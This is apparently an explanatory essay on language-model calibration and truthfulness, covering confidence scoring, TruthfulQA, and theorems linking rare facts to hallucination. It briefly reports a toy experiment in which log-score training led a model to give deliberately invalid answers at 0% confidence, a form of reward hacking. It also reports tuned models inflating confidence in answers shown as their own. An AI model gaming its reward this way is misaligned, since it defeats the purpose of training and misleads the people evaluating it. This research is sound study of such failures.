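In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues studied calibration on multiple-choice questions and introduced a test that is still in use. It asks a model whether a proposed answer is true and takes the probability of "true" as the model's confidence. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) documented that calibration worsened after post-training. Few other developers have reported calibration results. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini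 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

The best recent figures therefore come from models that anyone can download. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They measured expected calibration error by sorting the models' probabilities for the answer options into ten bins and averaging the gap between probability and accuracy across the bins. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero. They tested the tuned models both with a plain prompt and in the chat format most users see.

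| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

The average error rose from 0.06 to 0.19 with tuning and to 0.22 with the chat format, while accuracy improved by about four or five percentage points. Most of the increase in error came from the tuning. Within each family, the error rose less for the larger model.

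Asking the models to state their confidence did not help. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had them rate each of the four options as a percentage, the average error was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models in chat format. A model that gave every option 90% would have an error of 0.65, since only one option in four is right. The tuned models' ratings also depended on who seemed to have given the answer. Their average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on how the researchers asked, when the answer appeared as the model's own earlier response than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. This is evidence against treating the ratings as honest forecasts, because the researchers had chosen the answer in both cases and its place in the conversation was no evidence that it was right.

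*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 20 models on scientific and mathematical questions, collecting 685,000 long responses. Many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one answer label, whether or not it was right. Lowering all the probabilities afterwards can't restore calibration question by question, because they no longer separate easy questions from hard ones. Mistral's tuned models were an exception. Among models trained to reason at length, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options and kept more informative probabilities.

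Agreement between repeated answers remained much more reliable. Müller and colleagues drew ten responses to each prompt and found that the more often a model gave an answer, the more likely that answer was to be right, even after long reasoning. They think this extends Nakkiran and colleagues' findings to harder problems. The result is also in some tension with the earlier finding that written reasoning harms calibration.

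Differences in method may account for some of the conflict. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues looked at the most common answer to an open question. Müller and colleagues also used the correlation between confidence and accuracy as one of their main summary measures. A model whose confidence is always somewhat too low can do well on that measure and still be miscalibrated, and Nakkiran and colleagues found underconfidence in base models that reasoned. Both sets of results fit the view that agreement is a good sign of correctness even when its exact percentage is off.

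Other measurements of reasoning models are less encouraging. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports calibration errors above 0.3 for every starting model it evaluated on mathematical problems, mainly because the models were overconfident. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers increased their overconfidence.

### Scoring the confidence a model states

If post-training breaks calibration because its reward is not a proper score, an obvious fix is to add one. Developers can ask a model to state its confidence in an answer, then score that confidence once they know whether the answer was right. The score then applies to the confidence the user reads instead of to hidden token probabilities.

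Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do this with a version of the Brier score. The model answers a question and then writes a whole number from 0 to 100 as its percentage confidence. Let qᵢ be the probability that it writes the number i, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss is

Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

If the answer has a chance η of being right, the number i has an expected loss of η(1 − η) + (η − i/100)². Only the second term depends on i, and it is smallest for the percentage nearest to η. A model whose answer is right two times in three therefore does best by always writing 67. The loss is linear in the probabilities qᵢ of writing each number, so it pushes the model towards a single output, just as rewarding correct answers does. This is harmless here because the forecast is the number itself, not the probability that the model writes it.

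ConfTuner needed only 2,000 training examples and four minutes on four graphics processors. On HotpotQA, the question set used for training, it cut the calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.48 to 0.04. Averaged over HotpotQA and four other sets, the error fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama and from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen. As Li and colleagues note, a perfect theoretical incentive doesn't guarantee good results on new questions, which also depend on data quality, model design and the training process.

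They also trained the Llama model to state confidence in answers written by GPT-4o, whose internal workings they could not access. The Llama model's average error was 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. This is useful, but it weakens the case for reading stated confidence as a report of a model's own beliefs, because the Llama model had learned to predict when GPT-4o would be right without having GPT-4o's beliefs to report. Training a model on its own answers with the same score may likewise teach it to predict its errors as an outside observer would, regardless of what it internally represents about the question.

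Long responses contain many claims, and a single percentage cannot cover them all. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration for such texts through the forecasts of their readers. After reading a text, a reader gives probabilities for the possible answers to a related question, and the text is linguistically calibrated if those probabilities are calibrated. For instance, a doctor who reads a model's case notes should be able to make calibrated forecasts about the diagnosis.

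The training has two stages. In the first, a base model writes many responses to the same request, and another model summarises them, turning the frequency of each claim into a statement of confidence. If nine in ten responses to a music question name the same band, the summary might express 90% confidence in that answer. The base model then learns to write such summaries itself. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards each text with the logarithm of the probability that a reader of the text gives to the right answer. This training made long texts from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 significantly better calibrated than those of models tuned for factual accuracy, and similarly accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific questions and biographies, which were not part of the training.

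The log score is strictly proper for the reader's forecast and applies only indirectly to what the model writes. Suppose readers habitually treat "90% sure" as 70%. The reward would then favour writing "90% sure" about claims that are right 70% of the time. Readers would end up with the right probabilities, but the stated number would be false. Band and colleagues accordingly define linguistic calibration relative to a particular reader.

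Scoring confidence also becomes risky when the model can choose the answer it is rating. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a reward that gives one point for a right answer and adds a proper score for the stated confidence. Suppose the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. With the Brier score, giving that guess and honestly stating 30% confidence earns 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the honest guess is better. With the log score, the honest guess earns 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, so the deliberately wrong answer is better because it still earns 0.

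The paper reports this happening in a toy task where the model had to predict the next "arm" and could also name an invalid one. Training with the log score soon led the model to give the invalid answer almost every time, with 0% confidence. Its calibration error and accuracy were both 0.00. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02. Both scores are strictly proper, and both models' stated confidence closely matched their accuracy. Strict propriety ensures that reporting the true probability of being right gives the best expected score for a given answer, but it doesn't determine which answer the model will give.

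By 2026 there were many variants of this approach. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* grades the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, because improving one tended to harm the other. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares five methods and finds that a supervised first stage improves both calibration and accuracy in all of them. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) drops stated confidence and rewards a model when the agreement between its sampled answers tracks whether they are right. Base models acquire this property from log loss, and the reward is meant to restore it.

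### Calibrated and ignorant

Calibration alone doesn't show which answers are right. If two models each get 70 of the same 100 questions right, one might state 70% confidence in every answer, while the other states 100% for the 70 right answers and 0% for the 30 wrong ones. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second model's confidence lets a user identify the right answers. The first has a log loss of 0.61 nats per answer, and the second has zero. A calibrated model can also make frequent mistakes, and there are mathematical lower bounds on how often a calibrated base model must produce errors.

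A model can also be calibrated while leaving out information it represents internally, like a forecaster who gives the historical frequency of rain while her radar shows a storm front. Log loss discourages this omission when the information would help predict the text, but a reward based only on whether answers are correct does not.

Finally, the argument from local loss optimality applies to questions and answers like those in the training text. Under the loss, the "right" answer is the one that such text would give. For school arithmetic and trivia, that answer is usually true, which is why calibration about text looked like calibration about the world in most of these experiments. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect calibration to hold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about which people commonly have false beliefs.

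## Why the best forecast of text can be a false statement

The log loss compares a model's forecast with what somebody wrote, whether or not the writer was right. Suppose that writers in the training text follow "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time. The capital is in fact Canberra. The table scores three forecasts against the text and then against the fact:

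| Probability of Canberra | Expected log loss against the text (nats) | Log loss against the fact (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.357 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.010 |

Someone who wanted to inform a traveller about Australia would choose the last row. Pretraining favours the first row, because a model that gives Sydney 1% incurs a loss of 4.6 nats whenever a writer writes "Sydney". The Brier and spherical scores, which are also strictly proper, would favour the first row's 0.70 too.

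Real documents supply more context than five words. In an atlas, the sentence nearly always ends with Canberra, so a good model will give Canberra nearly all the probability. The 70% figure applies when the context gives no clue to how well informed the writer is. The simulator view covers how a model infers who is speaking.

### How often people write something and how likely it is to be true

In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) argue that the frequency of a sentence would equal the probability that it is true only if the text consisted entirely of faithful reports and events appeared in it as often as they happen. Ordinary text does not meet these conditions, partly because some writers are mistaken. They cite a 2022 survey in which about 10% of American adults said that the Earth is flat. A model that matched this population would give a flat Earth a probability of 10%, despite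 all the evidence. Writers also leave out what seems obvious. People seldom mention that a banana is yellow, and earlier research cited in the paper found language models biased towards describing bananas as green.

How often a claim appears in text can differ from how likely it is to be true, even when every writer is honest and well informed. Suppose a hundred commentators each think that a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. When asked who will win, they all name her, because she is the most likely winner. A perfect forecaster of their columns would give "she will win" a probability of 100%, although none of the commentators is that confident.

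A model's forecast also depends on how much people write about something. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measured the probability that 22 models gave to names without any question attached. This probability rose with the names' Wikipedia page views, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), between 40% and 70% of models' wrong answers named something more popular than the right answer, such as a better-known film director. Naming Sydney as the capital of Australia would be a mistake of this kind. The 40% to 70% range is weaker evidence than it looks, because right answers are often obscure, and even a random error would then tend to name something better known.

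To address this problem, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking most training text as a record that someone claimed x, to distinguish it from x itself.

### From a forecast to a sentence

Matching the text to the facts would not be enough to make a model's statements honest. A model that samples from the Australian forecast is like the forecaster who drew cards to decide what to announce. Three times in ten it will state, with no sign of doubt, that the capital is Sydney, even though it gave Canberra more than twice the probability.

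Wagner and Abend compare two ways of answering whether the Earth is flat. One model samples its answer from the survey responses, so about one user in ten reads a confident assertion that it is flat. The other always replies that most people think the Earth is round and a minority disagree despite the scientific evidence. Both sets of replies reflect the same division of opinion, but each user of the first model sees only one side. This would be a drawback even on questions where every opinion was reasonable.

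Wagner and Abend therefore want models to state their probabilities in their answers, as ConfTuner trains them to do. They accept that models often state poorly calibrated probabilities, but argue that better training can fix this, whereas correcting token probabilities would require different text or a different loss.

A simpler remedy is greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most likely token. In the example, it produces Canberra every time. If only 40% of writers name the right city and the rest split evenly among six wrong ones, greedy decoding still always gives the right answer, although most writers are wrong.

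Greedy decoding gives false answers more often than sampling when the most common answer is false. If 60% of writers name Sydney as Australia's capital and 40% name Canberra, a model that matches those frequencies will answer Canberra 40% of the time when sampled, but never under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding can also miss the most likely meaning, because it chooses one token at a time. Suppose 30% of replies are "Canberra", 30% are "It's Canberra" and 40% are "Sydney". Most replies name Canberra, but greedy decoding answers "Sydney" because that is the most likely first token. Whichever city it picks, the reply doesn't show how close the alternatives were in probability.

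### TruthfulQA and imitated falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests language models for imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that have a high probability in the model's training text. Better forecasting of that text makes these answers more likely. Other errors come from learning the text badly. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, an error that better forecasting of arithmetic texts would have corrected.

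The test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people answer falsely and discarded those that GPT-3 consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote the other 380 without checking them against the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. The models answered by greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause the false answers.

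The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person who could search the internet. It gave informative but false answers 42% of the time, compared with 6% for the person. Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

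This trend has other possible explanations. One is that small models said less, which made falsehoods easier to avoid. But larger models also did worse when they had to choose among given answers, where vagueness didn't help. Another is the selection of questions, since discarding those that GPT-3 got right was bound to lower the largest GPT-3's score. But the GPT-Neo/J models, which were not used to select the questions, showed the same trend, and the largest was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Together these checks are good evidence that models of that period repeated misconceptions because they had learned the text well.

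The trend did not last. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that scores now seem to rise with size even among base models, although they are unsure whether this holds for freely written answers. Base models still score well below chat models of similar general ability, so post-training probably accounts for much of the improvement. The rise among base models is consistent with the Australian example, because the true answer may have become the better forecast. Newer training text may contain more corrections of these misconceptions, or a better model may predict from the prompt that a careful answer will follow.

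Multiple-choice scores also measure things other than truthfulness. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules, such as picking the odd one out, could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Evans and his co-authors responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer, and found that models scored about the same on both versions.

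The new version also contains clues to which answers are true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that 25% of its true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A simple classifier using six such features of style, without the questions, picked out the true answers with 68.9% accuracy. Removing the most revealing pairs left 476 of 790 and hardly changed the ranking of 14 models. The test is therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how truthful any of them is. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), which extends this kind of test to other languages, also found that multiple-choice scores match human judgments less closely than grades from another language model do. These criticisms don't apply to Lin and colleagues' main results, because people graded answers that the models had written freely.

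*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models judge claims by truth or by plausibility. The experiment used saved copies of OLMo 3, a family of open models, from many points in pretraining. Each prompt labelled some obvious claims as true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then had to label common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that had picked up plausibility instead of truth from the examples would get these wrong.

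The copies kept switching between the two patterns, with no steady improvement, even though their loss and scores on ordinary tests were stable. A related test gave the 32-billion-parameter model sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3, followed by a sum that broke the sequence. The model's accuracy went from 81% to 0% and back to 81.7% over about 40 billion tokens of training, a small part of the whole run. Models with almost the same log loss can differ greatly in whether they follow the truth or a superficial pattern. But the Mercury test is narrower than TruthfulQA. Its examples fit both "true" and "sounds true", so a model that followed the wrong pattern may still have contained the right facts.

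### Why prediction requires knowledge of the world

The opposing argument is that much text is hard to predict without knowing about its subject, so a model that keeps lowering its loss on such text must pick up some of the regularities behind it. Next month's tide table depends on the moon, and the last line of a worked sum depends on arithmetic. The main reason people write that iron sinks is that it does. The model could also capture more than any single writer knows, since it can combine observations that thousands of people recorded separately.

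Forecasting text often requires knowing facts, which is a good reason to expect knowledge in a language model, but it doesn't imply that the model will state what it knows. A model needs to know that Canberra is Australia's capital to forecast the text of atlases, and it also needs to know how often people write that the capital is Sydney to forecast other text. Further training improves its forecasts of both the fact and the mistake.

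Models trained only on old text illustrate another limit. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They measured the log loss of this and other models on descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. For the models trained on historical text, the loss rose on events after their cut-off dates, while for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, it stayed comparatively flat. According to its developer, GPT-1905, which was trained on text from before 1905, has information about Lorentz's electron theory and Planck's early work but none about special relativity or the photon.

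A better predictor might work out some of what its sources missed. Simon Willison, who blogs about software and AI, quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Small historical models can't settle this, because a stronger model might succeed where they fail, and any success may be due to later text that slipped into their training data. For example, Luo and colleagues note that Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model with a 1930 cut-off, correctly identified the American president of 1936.

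Even a perfect forecaster of text may not output everything it has inferred. Suppose a model trained on text up to 1904 had derived special relativity from the experiments on light. If it then had to continue a physics textbook from that year on how light crosses empty space, its best forecast would still be a passage about the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. Predicting a passage about relativity instead would raise its log loss. There are also facts that a perfect forecaster could not infer. If every surviving account of a battle copies one chronicle, for example, predicting those accounts perfectly will not reveal whether the chronicler lied.

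### Whether truths agree and errors scatter

A more specific hope is that true statements have an advantage when the training text contradicts itself. A sum has one right answer and many wrong ones, and a model can compute the right answer from the question but cannot predict a random slip. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models on mathematical problems with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

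Earlier studies usually checked whether a model gave the right answer more probability than one particular wrong answer. This comparison is misleading when there are many possible errors. A model that merely copied the frequencies would give the right answer 50% and divide the other 50% among the errors, so it would win easily without preferring the truth. Krestnikov instead compared the right answer with all the possible errors together, so that copying the frequencies gives a share of about 50%. The table shows the results for models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on new problems:

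| Errors in the training text | Share of probability on the right answer |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 54.5–56.8% |
| One false rule, applied consistently | 49.3–50.7% |
| Varied, but predictable from one digit of the problem | 43.1–44.7% |

Models somewhat favoured the truth over unpredictable errors, but not over a consistent false rule. The last row is harder to interpret, because the models may have been less sure of the arithmetic. One exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem. With that rule, a model with 86 million parameters favoured the right answer in 55.6% of comparisons. When the errors were consistent, frequency had a strong effect. Models favoured the false version in 90% of comparisons if it was four times as common as the true one.

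Log loss does not reward even the advantage that correct answers have over unpredictable errors. Half the solutions in the text were wrong, so the best forecast gives the right answer a probability of 50%, and a model that gives it 55% has departed from that forecast in the direction of the truth. Krestnikov tried to explain this by the idea that networks prefer whatever has the shortest description, but the two experiments designed to test that idea did not support it.

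Scattered errors do less damage when a program picks the most likely answer. With greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors, but only 35.5% after training with a consistent false rule. Popular misconceptions resemble the consistent rule, because nearly everyone who is wrong about broken mirrors predicts seven years of bad luck, and most people who are wrong about Australia's capital name Sydney.

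### Truth inside the model

True statements also tend to appear together, since an accurate document is usually accurate throughout. Tracking whether the text so far is true can therefore help a model predict what comes next. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) develops this idea and tests it on Llama 3 8B with statements about which languages people speak. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity distinguished true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and final layers. False sentences earlier in the text still affected the model's predictions. Intervening on the internal encoding of truth tended to make the right answer more probable, even after false sentences.

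Training with log loss should make a model sensitive to earlier falsehoods. False statements, like true ones, tend to appear together, so a model that detects several in a row should assign a higher probability to another. An internal representation of truth can therefore help a model predict when a falsehood will come next.

Other research casts doubt on whether these internal signals represent truth in general. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which examined ten models on four sets of questions, concludes that the signals rely on superficial resemblance. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge about a subject, which it can do even when its answer is false. The errors it associates with such recall made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular.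 Common misconceptions are mostly about familiar subjects, so a signal of recall could be strong where people's beliefs are wrong. A method for extracting what a model knows would have to work on these misconceptions as well as on simple facts about who speaks French.

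## Why errors remain when the training text contains none

A language model can produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. Suppose the text gives many people's birthdays correctly but never mentions one particular woman's. If a user types her name followed by "was born on", a good model predicts a date, because a date almost always follows those words. The text holds no clue about which date, so the model gives each of the 365 days a similar probability. When it samples from these probabilities, it will name a specific day and will almost certainly be wrong.

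Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turn this example into a theorem. They use "hallucination" to mean a confident, plausible falsehood. They assume error-free training text to rule out copied falsehoods as an explanation, and they expect real models, which learn from flawed text, to do worse.

### From recognising errors to making them

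The proof compares generating true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and appear as often as they do in the training text, while the other half come at random from all the plausible false statements. Any language model can take this test. The examiner looks up the probability the model gives to each statement and marks the statement "valid" if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The theorem says that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on this test:

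err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. |V| and |E| are their sizes.
- p is the distribution of the training text, which gives E a probability of zero, and p̂ is the model's distribution.
- err is p̂(E), the probability that a statement generated by the model is false.
- err_iiv is the misclassification rate on the "is it valid?" test.
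- T is the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and δ is |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the gap between how often the model generates statements from T and how often they appear in the text.

The classifier can fail by accepting a false statement or by rejecting a true one. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The classifier accepts it only if the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, so the total probability that the model generates an accepted false statement is at least twice what these statements contribute to the classifier's error rate.

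For rejected truths, let B be the set of statements at or below the threshold. The true statements in B make up p(B)/2 of the test, and the model generates statements from B with total probability within δ of p(B). True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because each has probability at most 1/|E|. The rest of what the model generates from B must be false. Adding the two cases gives the theorem, which Kalai and colleagues prove in a more general form that covers responses to prompts.

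To see how the terms behave, suppose the training text always gives one person's correct birthday. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know".

| Model | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every date | 0.5 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 5.9 |
| Always the right date | 0 | 0 | below 0 | 0 | 0 |
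| Always "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 | below 0 | 0 | infinite |

The model in the first row, which has not learned the right date, rejects every date, including the right one, and the bound almost exactly matches its real error rate. The model in the last row has not learned the date either, yet it never outputs anything false. The bound allows this because δ is 1, but the model's log loss is infinite.

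### Where the log loss enters

The theorem holds for every language model, regardless of its training. The scoring rule matters only because it gives a reason to expect a small δ after pretraining.

Take a trained model and multiply the probability of every statement in T by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The total before rescaling is s·p̂(T) + 1 − p̂(T), so the expected log loss changes from L(1) to

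L(s) = L(1) − p(T) ln s + ln[s·p̂(T) + 1 − p̂(T)]

The second term is the reduction in loss from making statements in T more likely, weighted by how often they occur in the text. The third is the increase in loss from rescaling. At s = 1, the slope of this curve is p̂(T) − p(T), and its absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, some small change in s lowers the loss, so the model is not even at a local minimum.

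For example, if the model gives T a probability of 70% and its probability in the text is only 60%, the slope is 0.1. By the argument from local loss optimality, a long training run should already have corrected such a gap. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the work, Vempala describes any local optimum of the log loss as calibrated in this sense.

A small δ is a weak requirement, because even a model that gives every possible statement the same probability meets it perfectly, since T is then empty. The argument also assumes that the network can approximate the rescaling, which is plausible for a large network but unproven for any real one. The usual evidence for a small δ is a plot of GPT-4's calibration before reinforcement learning, but it covers multiple-choice questions, where the model picks a letter instead of composing a statement. Anyone with access to a model and its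 training text could estimate δ directly by comparing how often training samples and the model's own samples exceed the threshold.

### Facts that appear only once

To estimate the error rate, we need to know how often a model will encounter facts that its training text did not supply. Suppose a text contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday is mentioned only once. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text does not include that person's birthday. The next mention that someone writes is in almost the same position as the removed one, so there is also about a 20% chance that it concerns someone whose birthday is not in the text.

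This is the Good-Turing estimate of "missing mass", the total probability of everything that has not appeared in a sample. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953, a year after he proposed the logarithmic score for forecasters, and Kalai and colleagues credit the idea to Alan Turing. They call the share of examples that appear only once the singleton rate, sr. Its denominator is the number of training examples, not the number of people, so a celebrity whose birthday appears 500 times adds 500 to the denominator.

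If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, then, a calibrated base model should give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time. The full statement, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt, here 364. The third term shrinks slowly. With a singleton rate of 20% and no calibration error, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, and it takes a hundred million to guarantee 18%. "At least 20%" is therefore a good summary for very large training sets only.

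The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that training reveals nothing about a birthday missing from the text, so the true date can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training. However the classifier has labeled the 365 dates, it will on average misclassify half of the test items about that person, and the main theorem doubles this error rate.

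The supplement also describes a calibrated model that memorises every answer in the training text. For a person whose birthday it has not seen, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the text would, and otherwise picks a date at random. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so nobody can prove a much higher bound for calibrated models in general. The example also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. A model trained with log loss learns how often writers decline to answer a given question, and a writer who knows the birthday has no reason to decline merely because the model doesn't know it.

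Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version without prompts or abstentions. Their examples were statements about who ate what, when, where and why, such as a named woman's tuna sandwich last Tuesday. If half of such statements in the training text appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the meals it describes. They assumed that each document contains at most one such fact, that falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, and that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true. Their measure of miscalibration compares the model with the text at many levels of probability, whereas δ uses a single threshold, so the later theorem requires a weaker form of calibration.

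As with the forecaster who drew cards, a calibrated model's sentence doesn't show how evenly its forecast was spread. Asking again reveals the spread. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

### Models that escape the bound

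A model that matched an error-free distribution perfectly would make no errors, but matching it would take a prohibitive amount of training text. A model that only repeated its training statements would also make no errors. In the birthday example, it would put all its probability on statements that make up 80% of new text, so δ would be 0.2 and would cancel the singleton rate. Its log loss on new text would be infinite, like that of the model that always says "I don't know".

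The preprint therefore concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that looked up answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise declined to answer would never hallucinate. Post-training can also teach a model to abstain, but this has to move the model away from the distribution that log loss rewards, so a fully reliable assistant in this setting should be badly calibrated at predicting text.

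The bound is also of little use for facts that the text repeats. Nearly every capital city appears many times, so the singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get capitals wrong. References to books and articles should rarely be singletons either, because authors and publishers advertise their work in many places, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the networks store such facts less reliably than a database would. This explanation is consistent with their main theorem, which covers misclassification from any cause, but it means that rarity does not account for invented references.

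Other errors come from the way a model represents text. An older model that predicts each word from the previous two cannot tell whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" is too far back. If the two endings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however many examples of each it was trained on. Modern models have had similar trouble counting letters, since they read tokens rather than individual letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three D's in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

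### Tests and criticism

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the 2024 bound by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on lists of film facts. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false output rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is half the increase that perfect calibration would imply, which the bound allows because miscalibration also rose.

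The researchers then made some models miscalibrated on purpose. When they fine-tuned T5-small, a small language model, on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training, false output fell by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy on direct questions hardly changed, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. Late repetition made two versions of GPT-2 hallucinate more, but repetition at the start reduced their hallucinations by 8% to 10%. The experiments support the predicted link between rare facts and false output, but they don't establish a dependable remedy, and all the models were tiny by current standards.

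Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep two of the 2024 assumptions, that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If at most K statements are true and |U| statements are missing from the training text, each unseen statement has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. Any unseen statement a model produces is therefore very probably false, whether or not the model is calibrated. Miao and Kearns's experiment fits this account, since repeating examples steered the models back to statements they had already seen.

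Das and Srivastava also point out that this framework uses a weak notion of truth. A "fact" is anything that the source of the training text could produce, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, anything that might appear on Wikipedia counts as true. Their own experiment used customer reviews, and the judges decided only whether a generated text could be a review.

The most doubtful part of the 2024 theory is its assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. This suits facts such as people's birthdays or what they had for lunch. In science, however, known results make some new claims much more plausible than others, and if the assumption held there, a model could hardly ever discover anything. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a "frontier" of candidate statements that each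 have a real chance of being true. If that chance is one half, a model should make one discovery for every falsehood it produces on the frontier.

Researchers fine-tuned two openly available models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. As this share rose, the models more often named materials that entered a public database after the training data ended. A similar experiment with DNA sequences showed the same trend. On held-out materials from the original database, gpt-oss-20b produced more correct new formulas as the share rose, but also more false ones. When the researchers trained it on the same examples three or five times, its calibration worsened and the benefit of rare examples disappeared.

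These results bear on the birthday theorem only indirectly, because the experiment counted rare combinations of elements rather than rare facts. But they suggest that a developer who removes every tendency to make unsupported statements may also remove some correct guesses.

### Why tests of accuracy reward guessing

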